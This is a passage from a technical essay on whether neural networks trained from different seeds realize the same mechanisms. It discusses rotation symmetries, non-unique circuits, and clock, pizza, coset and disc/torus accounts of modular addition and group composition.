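Now rotate the space by 90 degrees with a matrix R that sends any point (a, b) to (−b, a). The features now lie along (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the same token has the activation Rh = (−1, 2). If the reading weights rotate as well, they become Rw = (−1, 3), and the later component gets

Rw·Rh = (−1)×(−1) + 3×2 = 7.

The result is the same for every h and w, because a rotation preserves lengths and angles (RᵀR = I). The two networks give the same outputs although their activations and weights differ. Problems arise when a researcher applies a tool fitted to the first network to the second. The first network's reading weights, applied to the second network's activation, give 3×(−1) + 1×2 = −1 instead of 7. The activation still contains all the information, but the tool reads along the wrong directions.

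This freedom does not extend to MLP neurons, because each neuron's non-linear function acts on one coordinate at a time. ReLU, a common choice, replaces negative numbers with zero. It leaves (2, 1) unchanged, but if that vector is first rotated by 90 degrees to (−1, 2), ReLU turns it into (0, 2), which rotates back to (2, 0), so the second feature is lost. One can still reorder ReLU neurons, or double a neuron's input weights and halve its output weights. McCann's list of symmetries for the bracket-tracking transformer includes both, along with reordering heads, rotating the small space inside each head, and rotating the residual stream. Rotating the residual stream is an exact symmetry only after one absorbs the normalisation step's scale factors into the neighbouring weights.

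### Procrustes alignment

To discount a rotation, a researcher first has to find it. *Procrustes alignment* does this from activations. Run the same text through both networks and record the activations at the same depth, with one row per token position, as matrices A and B. Subtract the average row from each. Then find the orthogonal matrix R that minimises

‖AR − B‖,

the square root of the sum of all squared differences. The answer has a closed form. If AᵀB has the singular value decomposition UΣVᵀ, the best R is UVᵀ. Because R can rotate or reflect the space but cannot stretch or bend it, any mismatch that remains after the best fit is not due to rotation.

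McCann applied this to nine versions of Pythia-70m, a language model with a 512-dimensional residual stream, each trained with a different seed. The tool to transfer was a *sparse autoencoder*, whose encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction, or column, per feature, weighted by those strengths. The columns together form the autoencoder's dictionary. McCann scored the rebuilt activations by explained variance, which is 1 for a perfect copy and 0 for always guessing the average activation.

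Without alignment, an autoencoder trained on one seed mostly failed on the others. Average explained variance across seven depths ranged from −2.11 to 0.75 and was negative at every depth from the third layer onwards. Applying a single rotation for each pair of networks at each depth raised it to between 0.85 and 0.99. Comparing only raw coordinates would have made the networks look unrelated. Coordinates also drift within one training run. Between step 3,000 and step 143,000 of one seed, explained variance at one layer was −0.86 without rotation and 0.73 with it.

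McCann concludes that networks trained from different seeds compute the same function in bases that differ by a uniformly random rotation, and that features are universal up to that rotation. The fitted rotations lie at an average distance of 31.99 from the identity matrix, close to the 32 expected for a random rotation, and their eigenvalues are spread as a random rotation's would be. These measurements don't rule out a mere relabelling of the coordinates, since shifting every coordinate along by one place also gives a distance of exactly 32 and evenly spread eigenvalues. McCann rules out relabelling separately, by showing that the rotations are hardly closer to the nearest permutation than chance would make them. But where activations occupy only a few of the 512 directions, as they do before the first layer, the fit leaves the rotation arbitrary in all the others, which could account for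 some of the apparent randomness.

### The matching dictionaries

A second result in the preprint is difficult to reconcile with this conclusion. McCann also trained a separate autoencoder on each seed and compared the dictionaries directly, without any rotation. At intermediate depths, at least 99% of the columns had a partner in the other seed's dictionary with a cosine above 0.5, and the average best cosine was 0.91 to 0.93. (A cosine of 1 means that two directions coincide, and 0 that they are perpendicular.)

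If one seed's features were a random rotation of another's, the columns should not match. Two random directions in 512 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, and even the best match among the 4,096 columns of a randomly rotated dictionary would usually be below 0.2. McCann's explanation is that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame. But a decoder has to reconstruct activations in their own frame, so if the activations have rotated, the decoder's columns should have rotated with them.

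The columns may match because the autoencoders started from the same random weights and their decoders moved little during training. A dictionary with eight times as many columns as dimensions can rebuild activations quite well from almost arbitrary directions if the encoder learns suitable strengths. In that case, the match would not be evidence about the language models. McCann does not report how the autoencoders were initialised, so this remains a guess. It would be easy to check by retraining them from different starting weights, or by rotating one dictionary with the fitted R before comparing it with the other. If features are universal up to rotation, the match should be close after the rotation and absent before it.

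The restored reconstruction may also be weak evidence that the two networks share features. In the bracket-tracking transformers, McCann found that an autoencoder reconstructed random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. An autoencoder that rebuilds noise this well will rebuild nearly anything with that mean and covariance. A rotation that aligns the means and covariances of two sets of activations could therefore restore reconstruction even if their features differed.

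A more direct test is whether a feature is active on the same tokens in both networks. In Pythia, the average correlation was 0.01 to 0.08 before rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it. Depending on depth, 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. Rotation therefore reveals a good deal of shared structure, but many features still behave differently. The residual stream is also a running sum, so a true symmetry would have to rotate it by the same R at every depth. Good fits from a separate R at each depth do not show that one rotation relates the two networks.

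The bracket-tracking transformers also still differed after McCann had searched for the best combination of symmetries. McCann used the first network to predict how much each of ten components matters in the others, and the predictions correlated with the measured effects at only 0.52 to 0.69. The networks behave almost identically, so if these differences reflect different mechanisms, this would be a case of multiple realization. But they could also come from a poor alignment. When McCann changed the search to minimise a weighted sum of the mismatches in weights and activations, both mismatches got worse. The true minimum of that sum can't be worse on both counts than a solution already found, so that search, at least, must have missed the minimum.

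Rotation does not explain the difference between Mutlu's digit classifiers either. Mutlu compared their layers using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two layers represent the same inputs as similar and is unaffected by rotation. On a scale where 0 means perfect agreement, the matched pairs averaged 0.139. After 50,000 steps of common training instead of 10,000, the score in five pairs was 0.190. Yet when Mutlu trained new linear classifiers on the two networks' activations, with 500 examples per digit, their accuracies differed by only 0.09 percentage points. The digits were thus about equally easy to read off from both networks, even though the representations had different shapes. Mutlu did not intervene on the activations, so it is unknown whether the later layers use them differently.

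### Many circuits in one network

The method of searching for a circuit can itself create differences. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual criteria pick out a single explanation of a network's behaviour. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive or (XOR), which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit by deleting everything else and checking the outputs. They found 85 circuits with perfect accuracy. When they interpreted the neurons in these circuits as logic gates such as AND and OR, each circuit had 536 consistent interpretations on average.

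Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit did not help. Méloux and colleagues wrote down two ways of building XOR from simpler gates and used interchange interventions to look for groups of neurons that carry the intermediate values. They found 159 mappings of the algorithms onto the network that passed every intervention perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm. The method can therefore mislead, because a researcher who tested only one of the algorithms would have found it and might have stopped there.

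If a search procedure returned one of the 85 circuits at random, two searches of the same network would return different circuits 84 times out of 85. If the two searches were on networks trained from different seeds, a careless researcher would attribute the difference to the seeds.

When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates, presumably because the network then had less spare capacity. They also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. Nobody can enumerate the circuits of a language model, so it is unclear whether the problem is as severe there. Méloux and colleagues also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique,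 since several may be equally good for predicting or controlling a network. Uniqueness does matter for comparing runs, because the comparison assumes that each network's circuit is a fact about that network.

A stricter standard would exclude some of these explanations. A circuit can give the right outputs when it runs alone even if the whole network normally relies on other parts. Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation should also account for the parts it leaves out, which is the purpose of Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion. Méloux and colleagues also found that choosing the sparsest circuit did not single out one explanation.

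### Circuits that change with the prompts

The same problem appears in language models. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied a copying task in which a model is given A B C D, some other tokens and then A B C, and has to continue with D. They kept the task fixed but drew the tokens from four frequency bands in the training data, from rare to common, with a mixed sample as a control. For each of five Pythia models, they ran a standard search algorithm three times per condition, which gave 75 circuits. The algorithm goes through the connections between components and removes those with little effect on the output.

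The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. These differences don't show that the models copy rare and common tokens by different mechanisms. The connections that appeared only in one band's circuits also improved copying in the other bands, and a core of connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. Interchange interventions between bands also worked, so the components carried the same information about rare and common tokens. Repeated searches within one band also gave different circuits, so Bayat Makou and colleagues suggest that the algorithm picks one of many interchangeable circuits each time.

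A null result like this could mean that the tests were too weak to find real differences. To check, the researchers trained small transformers to either copy a token from the prompt or ignore the prompt and give a memorised answer, depending on a cue. In six trained models, they confirmed by ablation that the two rules relied on different components. The same tests then detected differences in both structure and function. This makes the null result more convincing, but the tests could still have missed accuracy differences smaller than about one to three percentage points, depending on the model, and they could not detect specialisation inside a component.

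Many studies evaluate a circuit by keeping all the outgoing connections of its components, including ones that the search had rejected. The researchers found that this raised the apparent accuracy of some circuits by as much as 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the selected connections. Almost any circuit will look complete under such a lenient test because so many extra connections are kept.

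Differences between prompt templates may account for some of the variation that looks like noise. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite work by Franco and colleagues (2026), who traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt and found that the circuits fall into families. If one team studies GPT-2 small on one set of templates and another studies a retrained copy on a different set, the difference in templates alone may lead them to find different circuits.

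### Spare parts

Separate groups of neurons can produce the same effect even on the same prompt. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested three language models with one to two billion parameters on two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The first step gives Simba and the second gives Scar. For each question, Yavuz chose twelve MLP neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first-step question. The models then preferred the intermediate answer (Simba in this example) in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing the activations of twelve random neurons never had this effect.

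Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Often a few neurons were enough to switch the preference, and in 17 of the 28 cases two subsets with no neuron in common could each do it. Such pairs were more frequent when the model initially had only a slight preference for the correct answer (13 of 15 cases) than when its preference was stronger (4 of 13). This pattern is only suggestive, because Yavuz chose the dividing line between slight and stronger preferences after seeing some of the data. It is plausible, though, since a smaller change is enough to overturn a weak preference.

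The twelve neurons together may be better described as one realizer with some redundancy than as two realizers of the same role. All twelve are active together in the unmodified network, and showing that either of two subsets can push the answer over a threshold does not show that either performs the role alone.

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows how ablation can suggest a role that a group of neurons does not have. In a smaller model, setting twelve neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the twelve neurons' activations with those from *other* capital questions barely changed the preference. Their activations were nearly constant across questions, so they supplied something the model needed but apparently nothing about the particular country. If a retrained network supplied the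 same constant signal through other neurons, that would not be a second way of storing capitals.

Backup heads, such as those that take over from ablated name movers in GPT-2 small, raise a related problem within a single network. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability*, one system may realize the same mental kind through different physical states at different times, which is a more radical claim than saying that differently built creatures share a mental kind. But if the backup heads copy names in the same way as the name movers, the case fails Polger and Shapiro's test, because the mechanism is the same before and after the ablation even though the heads are different.

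Backup heads make ablation alone unreliable for comparing seeds. Suppose two networks have the same kind of name mover, but only one has good backups. Ablating the name mover will greatly reduce performance in the network without good backups and barely affect it in the other, so it will seem that only the first network uses such a head. Path patching from the head to the output would show that the head does the same thing in both. The networks would still differ in how they respond to damage, but compensating for damage is a separate role from moving the name in an intact network.

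The choice of components to compare can also mislead. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) splits the weights of a small language model into pieces that can be removed when the text being processed doesn't require them. In the attention layers, these pieces typically spanned several heads, even for simple behaviour such as attending to the previous token. If two training runs distribute the same computation differently among their heads, a head-by-head comparison may find a difference in mechanism that disappears with a better choice of components.

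### A checklist for comparing runs

These results suggest what a researcher should do before claiming that two training runs realize a role differently:

1. State the task, the range of inputs and the tests for the role in advance. Check that the networks agree on individual inputs as well as in their average scores.
2. Match components by what they do, after allowing for reordering, rescaling and rotation. Fit any rotation on one sample of text and test it on another.
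3. Repeat the search for a circuit within each network, using the same kinds of prompts throughout. If two searches of one network share 60% of their connections and searches of two networks share 58%, the seed explains very little.
4. Test whether the counterparts of one network's circuit also suffice in the other network, keeping only the selected connections.
5. Replace activations with ones from comparable inputs as well as ablating them, and measure direct effects on the output, so that constant signals and backup heads do not pass for differences in mechanism.
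6. Try the whole procedure on networks that are known to use different mechanisms, to confirm that it can tell them apart.
7. Describe the difference in mechanism, explain how it contributes to the role, and find an intervention for which the two mechanisms predict different results.

The seventh step corresponds to Polger and Shapiro's third and fourth conditions. Such an intervention exists for induction heads. Suppose we take the text A B … A and change the record at B of the preceding token from A to C. A head that matches shifted keys should stop attending to B, because no key now matches A. A head that finds B by adding one to the position of the first A should still attend to B. Changing the recorded position of the first A should instead disrupt the second head but not the first. If two training runs showed this crossed pattern and still agreed on ordinary text, the difference between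 them would be more than the equivalent of a longer lever.

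## Small networks trained on modular addition and group operations

Addition modulo p keeps only the remainder after division by p. Modulo 12, for example, 10 + 3 = 1, as on a clock face. Researchers often train small networks on this task because there are only p² possible inputs and the mathematics is well understood, so they can compare whole mechanisms instead of single heads or neurons. The task also defines the role precisely, since the network must give its highest logit to a + b modulo p for every pair of inputs a and b. Two networks that do this give the same answer on every input, unlike Mutlu's digit classifiers, although their logits for the wrong answers can still differ.

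### Numbers on a circle

The usual solution places the numbers on a circle. It uses a whole number f between 1 and p − 1, called the frequency, to set an angle k = 2πf/p. The network's embedding represents a as the point (cos ka, sin ka). Adding 1 to a turns the point by the angle k, and after p steps the point is back where it started, just as addition modulo p returns to the same number. The network then gives each candidate answer c a logit proportional to cos(k(a + b − c)). If p is prime, this cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only at the right answer. The solution is named after Fourier analysis, which uses sines and cosines of this kind. Neel Nanda and colleagues found it in a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, as Chughtai and colleagues recount.

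One circle is enough in principle, but the right answer's logit is only slightly higher than its neighbours'. With p = 59 and f = 1, the right answer has a logit of 1 and its neighbours have logits of about 0.994. Trained networks therefore use several frequencies and add up the cosines. Each frequency puts the numbers in a different order around the circle, so answers that are close together on one circle are far apart on another. With f = 1, the neighbours of 10 are 9 and 11. With f = 17, adding 7 to a number turns its point by 119/59 of a circle, which is two full turns plus 1/59, so the neighbours of 10 are 3 and 17.

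### The clock and the pizza

There is more than one way to get from the two points to the logits. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, distinguish two algorithms that both start from circular embeddings. The *clock* algorithm adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

cos(k(a + b)) = cos ka · cos kb − sin ka · sin kb
sin(k(a + b)) = sin ka · cos kb + cos ka · sin kb.

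It then compares the resulting point with the point for each candidate c, which gives the logit

Q(clock) = cos(k(a + b − c)).

The network has to multiply numbers from one token by numbers from the other. Attention can do this because the weight a head computes from one token scales what it takes from another.

The *pizza* algorithm takes the midpoint of the two points, which needs only addition:

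½(cos ka + cos kb, sin ka + sin kb) = cos(k(a − b)/2) · (cos(k(a + b)/2), sin(k(a + b)/2)).

The midpoint lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre at half the required angle. To double the angle, the network can use absolute values, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and ReLU neurons can easily compute absolute values. Comparing the result with each candidate gives

Q(pizza) = |cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c)).

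All midpoints with the same answer lie on one line through the centre. The points nearest to that line form two opposite wedges, like slices of a pizza.

For 10 + 3 modulo 12 with f = 1, k is 30 degrees. The clock algorithm adds 300 and 90 degrees to get 390, which is equivalent to 30 degrees, the position of 1. The logit for 1 is cos 0 = 1, and the logit for 2 is cos 30° = 0.87. The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint of (0.50, −0.87) and (0, 1), which is (0.25, 0.07). This point is at an angle of 15 degrees and 0.26 from the centre. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1, but the logits for 1 and 2 are only 0.26 and 0.22.

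| Sum modulo 12 | Clock: correct logit | Clock: lead over next answer | Pizza: correct logit | Pizza: lead over next answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 7 = 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 10 + 3 = 1 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.03 |
| 10 + 4 = 2 | 1 | 0.13 | 0 | 0 |

The pizza algorithm fails in the last row because 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre, which has no direction. With an odd p such as 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but the factor |cos(k(a − b)/2)| still falls to 0.027 for the worst pairs. A network with several circles can still work, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle usually aren't on another.

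The two algorithms share the overall role and the role of the embedding. They differ in the operation used in the middle step and in which component can carry it out.

### When each algorithm appears

Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59 and varied how much the attention heads could do. They replaced each head's attention matrix M with

M′ = αM + (1 − α)J,

where J is a matrix of ones and α is the "attention rate". At α = 1 attention works normally. At α = 0 the heads give both tokens the same fixed weight, so attention can add but not multiply. Zhong and colleagues drew α at random for each run, first at a fixed width of 128, then at widths from 32 to 512, and then in networks with two to four layers. They kept only runs that reached 100% accuracy on held-out pairs.

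To classify the networks automatically, they used two measures. *Gradient symmetricity* is the average cosine similarity between a logit's gradients with respect to the embeddings of a and b. If a network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, as the pizza algorithm does, the gradients are equal and the measure is 1. *Distance irrelevance* compares how much the correct logit varies among pairs with the same difference a − b to how much it varies overall. It is near 0 if the difference determines the correct logit, and near 1 if the difference has no effect. Their example with constant attention scored 0.99 for gradient symmetricity and 0.17 for distance irrelevance, while their example with normal attention scored 0.33 and 0.85.

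They also edited the embeddings of both networks to leave only one circle. The constant-attention network's overall accuracy fell to 33%, and its accuracy at certain values of a − b fell to zero, as expected if it uses the pizza algorithm. In the network with normal attention, accuracy did not depend on a − b. This is better evidence of a difference in mechanism than either measure, because the same intervention should affect the two algorithms differently.

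Networks mostly learned the pizza algorithm at low attention rates and the clock algorithm at high ones, and wider networks needed a higher rate to learn the clock. Some networks fell in between, possibly because they used some circles for one algorithm and some for the other. Zhong and colleagues plot the individual runs but give no totals for the two algorithms. They report that, by a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks and 6% to 12% of the deeper ones had circular embeddings. Others had embeddings shaped like lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these networks' algorithms for later study. The pizza and clock algorithms may therefore describe only a minority of the solutions.

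Most of this variation comes from changing the architecture, since α limits what attention can compute. But the architecture doesn't fully determine the algorithm. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues obtained a network with normal attention and a width of 1,024 that met both criteria for a pizza. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), by contrast, finds the same result for every seed when it compares learning rules on addition modulo 31. Under every rule that led the network to generalise, the networks look like clocks, with a distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990. The same paper shows that fitting the logit formulas is a poor way to tell the algorithms apart, because each formula explains 81% of the variance of the other algorithm's artificial logits.

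### Inside a pizza network

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked out how the neurons of a constant-attention transformer double the angle. Each neuron mostly responds to a single frequency. It reads the midpoint with its own phase φ, an offset that sets the direction to which it responds most, and it writes to the logits with twice that phase. If the phases are spread evenly, the sum over many neurons approximates an integral over φ from −π to π:

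∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)).

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to the area under the curve. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the sum of the rectangles differed from the integral by 3% to 5%. A whole group of neurons therefore realizes the doubling step. Another network could have the same phases in different neurons, or a slightly different set of phases, and still approximate the same integral.

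Yip and colleagues then checked 151 networks trained from different seeds. In 100 of them, each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency, apart from neurons with a mostly constant input. In another 27, fewer than ten of the 512 neurons were exceptions. In 78 of the 100, the output phase was close to twice the input phase at every important frequency. The mechanism thus recurred in many runs, though not in all, but the frequencies varied from seed to seed. Most networks used three to five frequencies, and across the networks these were spread roughly evenly over the possible values.

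By Polger and Shapiro's criteria, a difference in frequency does not seem to count as multiple realization, just as a difference in the length of a lever would not. When p is prime, multiplying every number by the same non-zero constant m modulo p only reorders the numbers, and it preserves addition because m(a + b) = ma + mb. A circle with frequency 17 is therefore a circle with frequency 1 on which the numbers appear in a different order. The frequency affects which wrong answers get high logits, but the network finds the right answer in the same way.

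Yip and colleagues also found that the logits of these supposed pizza networks fit the clock formula better than the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. Most neurons also respond weakly to twice their main frequency, which adds a term proportional to

−cos(k(a − b)) · cos(k(a + b − c)).

This term helps the right answer most when a and b are nearly opposite, where the pizza algorithm is weakest. When Yip and colleagues considered only the part of the neurons' output that comes from absolute values, the order reversed, with 0.99 for the pizza formula and 0.85 for the clock formula. A network's outputs can therefore resemble those of the clock algorithm even when its neurons implement the pizza algorithm, so researchers can't infer the mechanism from the logits alone.

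### From addition to group composition

A *group* is a set with an associative operation that combines any two elements into a third, an identity element that changes nothing, and an inverse for every element. Addition modulo p is one example. Another is S5, the 120 ways of rearranging five items, where combining two rearrangements means doing one after the other. Chughtai and colleagues asked whether one algorithm could explain how networks learn to combine the elements of any finite group.

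Their proposal, group composition via representations, relies on a standard tool of algebra. A *representation* ρ assigns a matrix to every group element so that ρ(a)ρ(b) = ρ(ab). The algorithm has three steps:

1. Look up the matrices ρ(a) and ρ(b).
2. Multiply them to get ρ(ab).
3. For each candidate c, multiply by ρ(c⁻¹) and add up the diagonal entries. The result, called the *character* of abc⁻¹, is largest when c = ab, because abc⁻¹ is then the identity.

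For addition modulo p, ρ(a) is the matrix that rotates the plane by the angle ka, and the character is 2cos(k(a + b − c)), so the clock algorithm is a special case.

In their main network, trained on S5, Chughtai and colleagues found traces of two representations. The sign representation assigns 1 to a rearrangement made of an even number of swaps and −1 to one made of an odd number. The standard representation assigns each rearrangement a 4 × 4 matrix. Of the 128 neurons, 7 belonged to the sign representation, 119 to the standard one, and 2 never fired. Removing the standard representation's ρ(ab) from the neurons' activity raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, worse than random guessing.

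Chughtai and colleagues trained two architectures on seven groups, with four seeds each, and found that the same algorithm fitted all the networks. But when they trained 50 networks on S5 that differed only in seed, the networks learned different representations. The sign and standard representations were the most common, three others appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Most networks used two representations, though some used more. Transformers consistently used fewer than networks without attention, despite having more parameters. Because of this variation, the researchers favoured weak universality over strong universality.

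Networks that use different representations differ more than networks that use different frequencies. In the standard representation, a rearrangement's character is the number of items it leaves in place, minus one. This is 4 for the identity and 2 for a swap of two items, so the right answer leads by 2. One of the less common representations multiplies the standard one by the sign. A swap then has the character −2, and the best wrong answers score 1, so the right answer leads by 3. A network that used only the standard representation would rank answers one swap away from the right one second, while a network that used only the other would rank them last. No relabelling of S5 turns one representation into the other. If the proposed algorithm is right, its three steps have the same roles in every network, but the matrices in those roles and the patterns of near misses vary with the seed. The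 larger lead fits Chughtai and colleagues' remark that the less common representation performs better for the same total size of weights, which makes it odd that networks learn it less often.

### Representations or cosets?

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) proposed a different account of the same kind of network. They described a "coset circuit" in networks trained on S5, also analysed S6, and tested their account with ablations and interchange interventions. A *coset* is the set obtained by combining every member of a subgroup with one fixed element. For example, the 24 rearrangements that leave item 5 in place form a subgroup of S5, and the 24 that move item 5 to position 3 form one of its cosets.

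Knowing which cosets a and b belong to narrows down the answer. Suppose b acts first and moves the item in position 2 to position 5, and a then moves the item in position 5 to position 3. The combination moves the item in position 2 to position 3, whatever else a and b do. Only 24 of the 120 rearrangements do this. A network that combines enough such facts can find the answer without multiplying matrices.

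Much of the evidence for the first account fits the second equally well. Whether a rearrangement moves position 2 to position 3 is a yes-or-no fact, and such facts can be written as a constant plus a combination of entries from the standard representation's matrices. Similarly, the even and odd rearrangements are the two cosets of a subgroup, and the sign representation distinguishes them. An embedding that records these cosets therefore lies in the same subspaces as one that records the matrices, and removing ρ(ab) from the neurons would also remove the coset facts about ab.

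The two accounts disagree about how the neurons get from a and b to ab, the step for which Chughtai and colleagues had the weakest evidence. In the neurons for the standard representation, ρ(ab) accounted for only 11% of the variance, while ρ(a) and ρ(b) accounted for 77% and 12% remained unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues showed that the loss depends only on the ρ(ab) part, but either proposed process could produce that part.

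Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, described a third circuit, based on a ρ-set, their term for a finite set of vectors that the matrices of a representation permute. For the standard representation of S5, the five corners of a regular four-dimensional simplex are one such set. The permutations that send the second corner to the third form a coset, so in this case the same structure can be described in terms of either representations or cosets.

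Wu and colleagues checked their account with *compact proofs*, which guarantee something about a network's performance with less computation than running it on every input. Yip and colleagues used the same kind of proof for their pizza networks, and point out that an explanation that treats a layer as a black box saves no computation, because one still has to run that layer on every input. Compact proofs therefore test explanations of the step that the representation and coset accounts dispute. If the ρ-set account is right, those two accounts were partial descriptions of one mechanism, and their disagreement was not evidence of multiple realization. Which representations appear would still vary between seeds.

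### The approximate Chinese Remainder account

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that clocks, pizzas and networks without attention all follow one abstract algorithm. They model it on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which says that if n is a product of factors with no common divisor, the remainders on division by those factors determine a number modulo n. For example, when n = 91 = 7 × 13, the numbers with remainder 3 modulo 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, the numbers with remainder 10 modulo 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on, and 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 on both lists.

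Each list is a coset. A prime number such as 59 has no factors that give cosets of this kind, so McCracken and colleagues introduce *approximate cosets*, which are runs of neighbours on the circle for a given frequency. With p = 59 and f = 17, for example, 3, 10 and 17 form one. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to a stretch of its circle, and stretches from different circles overlap mainly at the right answer.

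The account assumes that the input to each first-layer neuron, before the ReLU, has the form

cos(ka + φ₁) + cos(kb + φ₂),

with one phase for each number. McCracken and colleagues call this a *simple neuron*. They also prove that a number of frequencies proportional to log n is enough to separate the right answer from the rest. If the network picks m frequencies at random and adds up their cosines, the right answer leads by more than δm with a probability of at least ρ when

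m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

For n = 59, δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, this gives m > 4.65, so five frequencies are enough. That is close to the three to five that Yip and colleagues found in most of their networks.

McCracken and colleagues tested the account on networks with one to four layers. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of n, except in networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding, which used about n/2. When they replaced the neurons with fitted sine waves, the networks kept their full accuracy under a wide range of training settings. Simple neurons were enough for the first layer, even in transformers with normal attention, which counts against the idea that attention has already multiplied the two inputs by that point. The architectures differed in later layers, where transformers needed terms in a + b that networks without attention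 did not need.

The claim about approximate cosets adds less than it seems to, because the definition allows a run of any length, and if a neuron's input is a single wave around the circle, its positive values necessarily form one run. The evidence therefore supports the simple-neuron model and the logarithmic number of frequencies more than it supports a common algorithm. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) proves that idealised ReLU networks built from cosine waves and ones built from square waves both reach perfect accuracy as the hidden layer grows. Both would fit a description in terms of runs on a circle, so that description leaves the shape of the wave open.

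McCracken and colleagues accept that the implementation can vary. They compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which a programmer can write with a queue or a linked list, and say that clock and pizza circuits may compute the features in very different ways. Their algorithm is therefore a more detailed description of the role, as narrowing the answer on each circle and combining the results. It doesn't show that the networks share a realizer. They also conjecture that networks learn approximate cosets for every group, but they list the lack of tests on groups between addition and permutations as a core limitation.

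### Discs and tori

A later study by some of the same researchers makes a stronger claim about the realizers themselves. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, consider all the first-layer neurons for one frequency together and ask what shape their inputs form as a and b vary. If the two phases are equal in every neuron, each neuron's input is

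(cos ka + cos kb) cos φ − (sin ka + sin kb) sin φ.

If a neuron's phases for a and b are equal throughout the group, the group depends on only two numbers, twice the coordinates of the pizza algorithm's midpoint, and the inputs form a disc. If the phases differ, the group depends on all four of cos ka, sin ka, cos kb and sin kb, and the inputs form a torus, the surface of a ring. The theorem assumes simple neurons, phases with the same distribution for a and b, and enough spread in those phases. Under these conditions, the first layer cannot contain the clock's representation, a circle that depends only on a + b.

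To see which case trained networks fall into, the researchers recorded which pair (a, b) most strongly activates each neuron in hundreds of networks. That pair has a = b if the neuron's phases are equal. Most neurons were on or near a = b in transformers with either constant or normal attention. The difference between the distributions for the two kinds of transformer was statistically significant but small, with a distance below 0.04 on a measure where 0 means identical. Networks that concatenate the two embeddings instead of adding them were 0.17 to 0.29 away from all the others. Across 100 seeds of each design, the first layer was mostly a disc in both kinds of transformer and in networks that add the embeddings, and a torus in those that concatenate them.

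Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also re-examined a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both networks, two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variance, and the inputs formed a disc. The clock network's neurons also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, which was supposed to be characteristic of a pizza network. On this evidence, the two networks have much more in common than Zhong and colleagues thought.

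But the earlier results for clocks still need an explanation. If a network used only the sum of the two embeddings, its gradients would be symmetric, but the gradients in Zhong and colleagues' example were not. With only one circle left, that network's accuracy did not depend on a − b, whereas on a disc all nearly opposite pairs fall close to the centre, where the answers are hard to tell apart. Such a network probably carries some information outside the disc. A signal with 1% of the variance can have a tenth of the amplitude, so slightly unequal phases might be enough to supply this information. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also found a few neurons in networks with normal attention that carry an extra term in a + b. One could test this explanation by projecting the clock's activations onto the disc and checking whether the network still adds correctly.

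The older measures also separate the two kinds of transformer better than the claim that they are nearly identical suggests. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed gradient symmetricity over all 59³ combinations of a, b and c, and in their table they label the gap between constant and normal attention a very strong difference. The two distributions still overlap, so the measure can't classify every network.

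The disc and the torus are a better candidate for multiple realization than the clock and the pizza. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that, for any prescribed non-zero frequencies, wide ReLU networks with independent random phases (the torus case) add correctly with a probability that approaches 1 as the width grows. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues regard both shapes as cases of universality because the disc is a linear projection of the torus. But the projection loses information, because it brings opposite pairs together at the centre, while the torus keeps them apart. This difference affects how each network finds the sum. If one removed all frequencies but one, a network with a disc should fail on nearly opposite pairs, and a network with a torus should not.

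Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also suggest that every architecture computes the same map from a torus to a circle, in different stages. That map takes the angles of a and b to the angle of a + b, so it is modular addition expressed with points on circles. Any network that solves the task with circular embeddings has to compute it. At that level the networks share a role, though their realizers can differ in the stages they use to compute the map.

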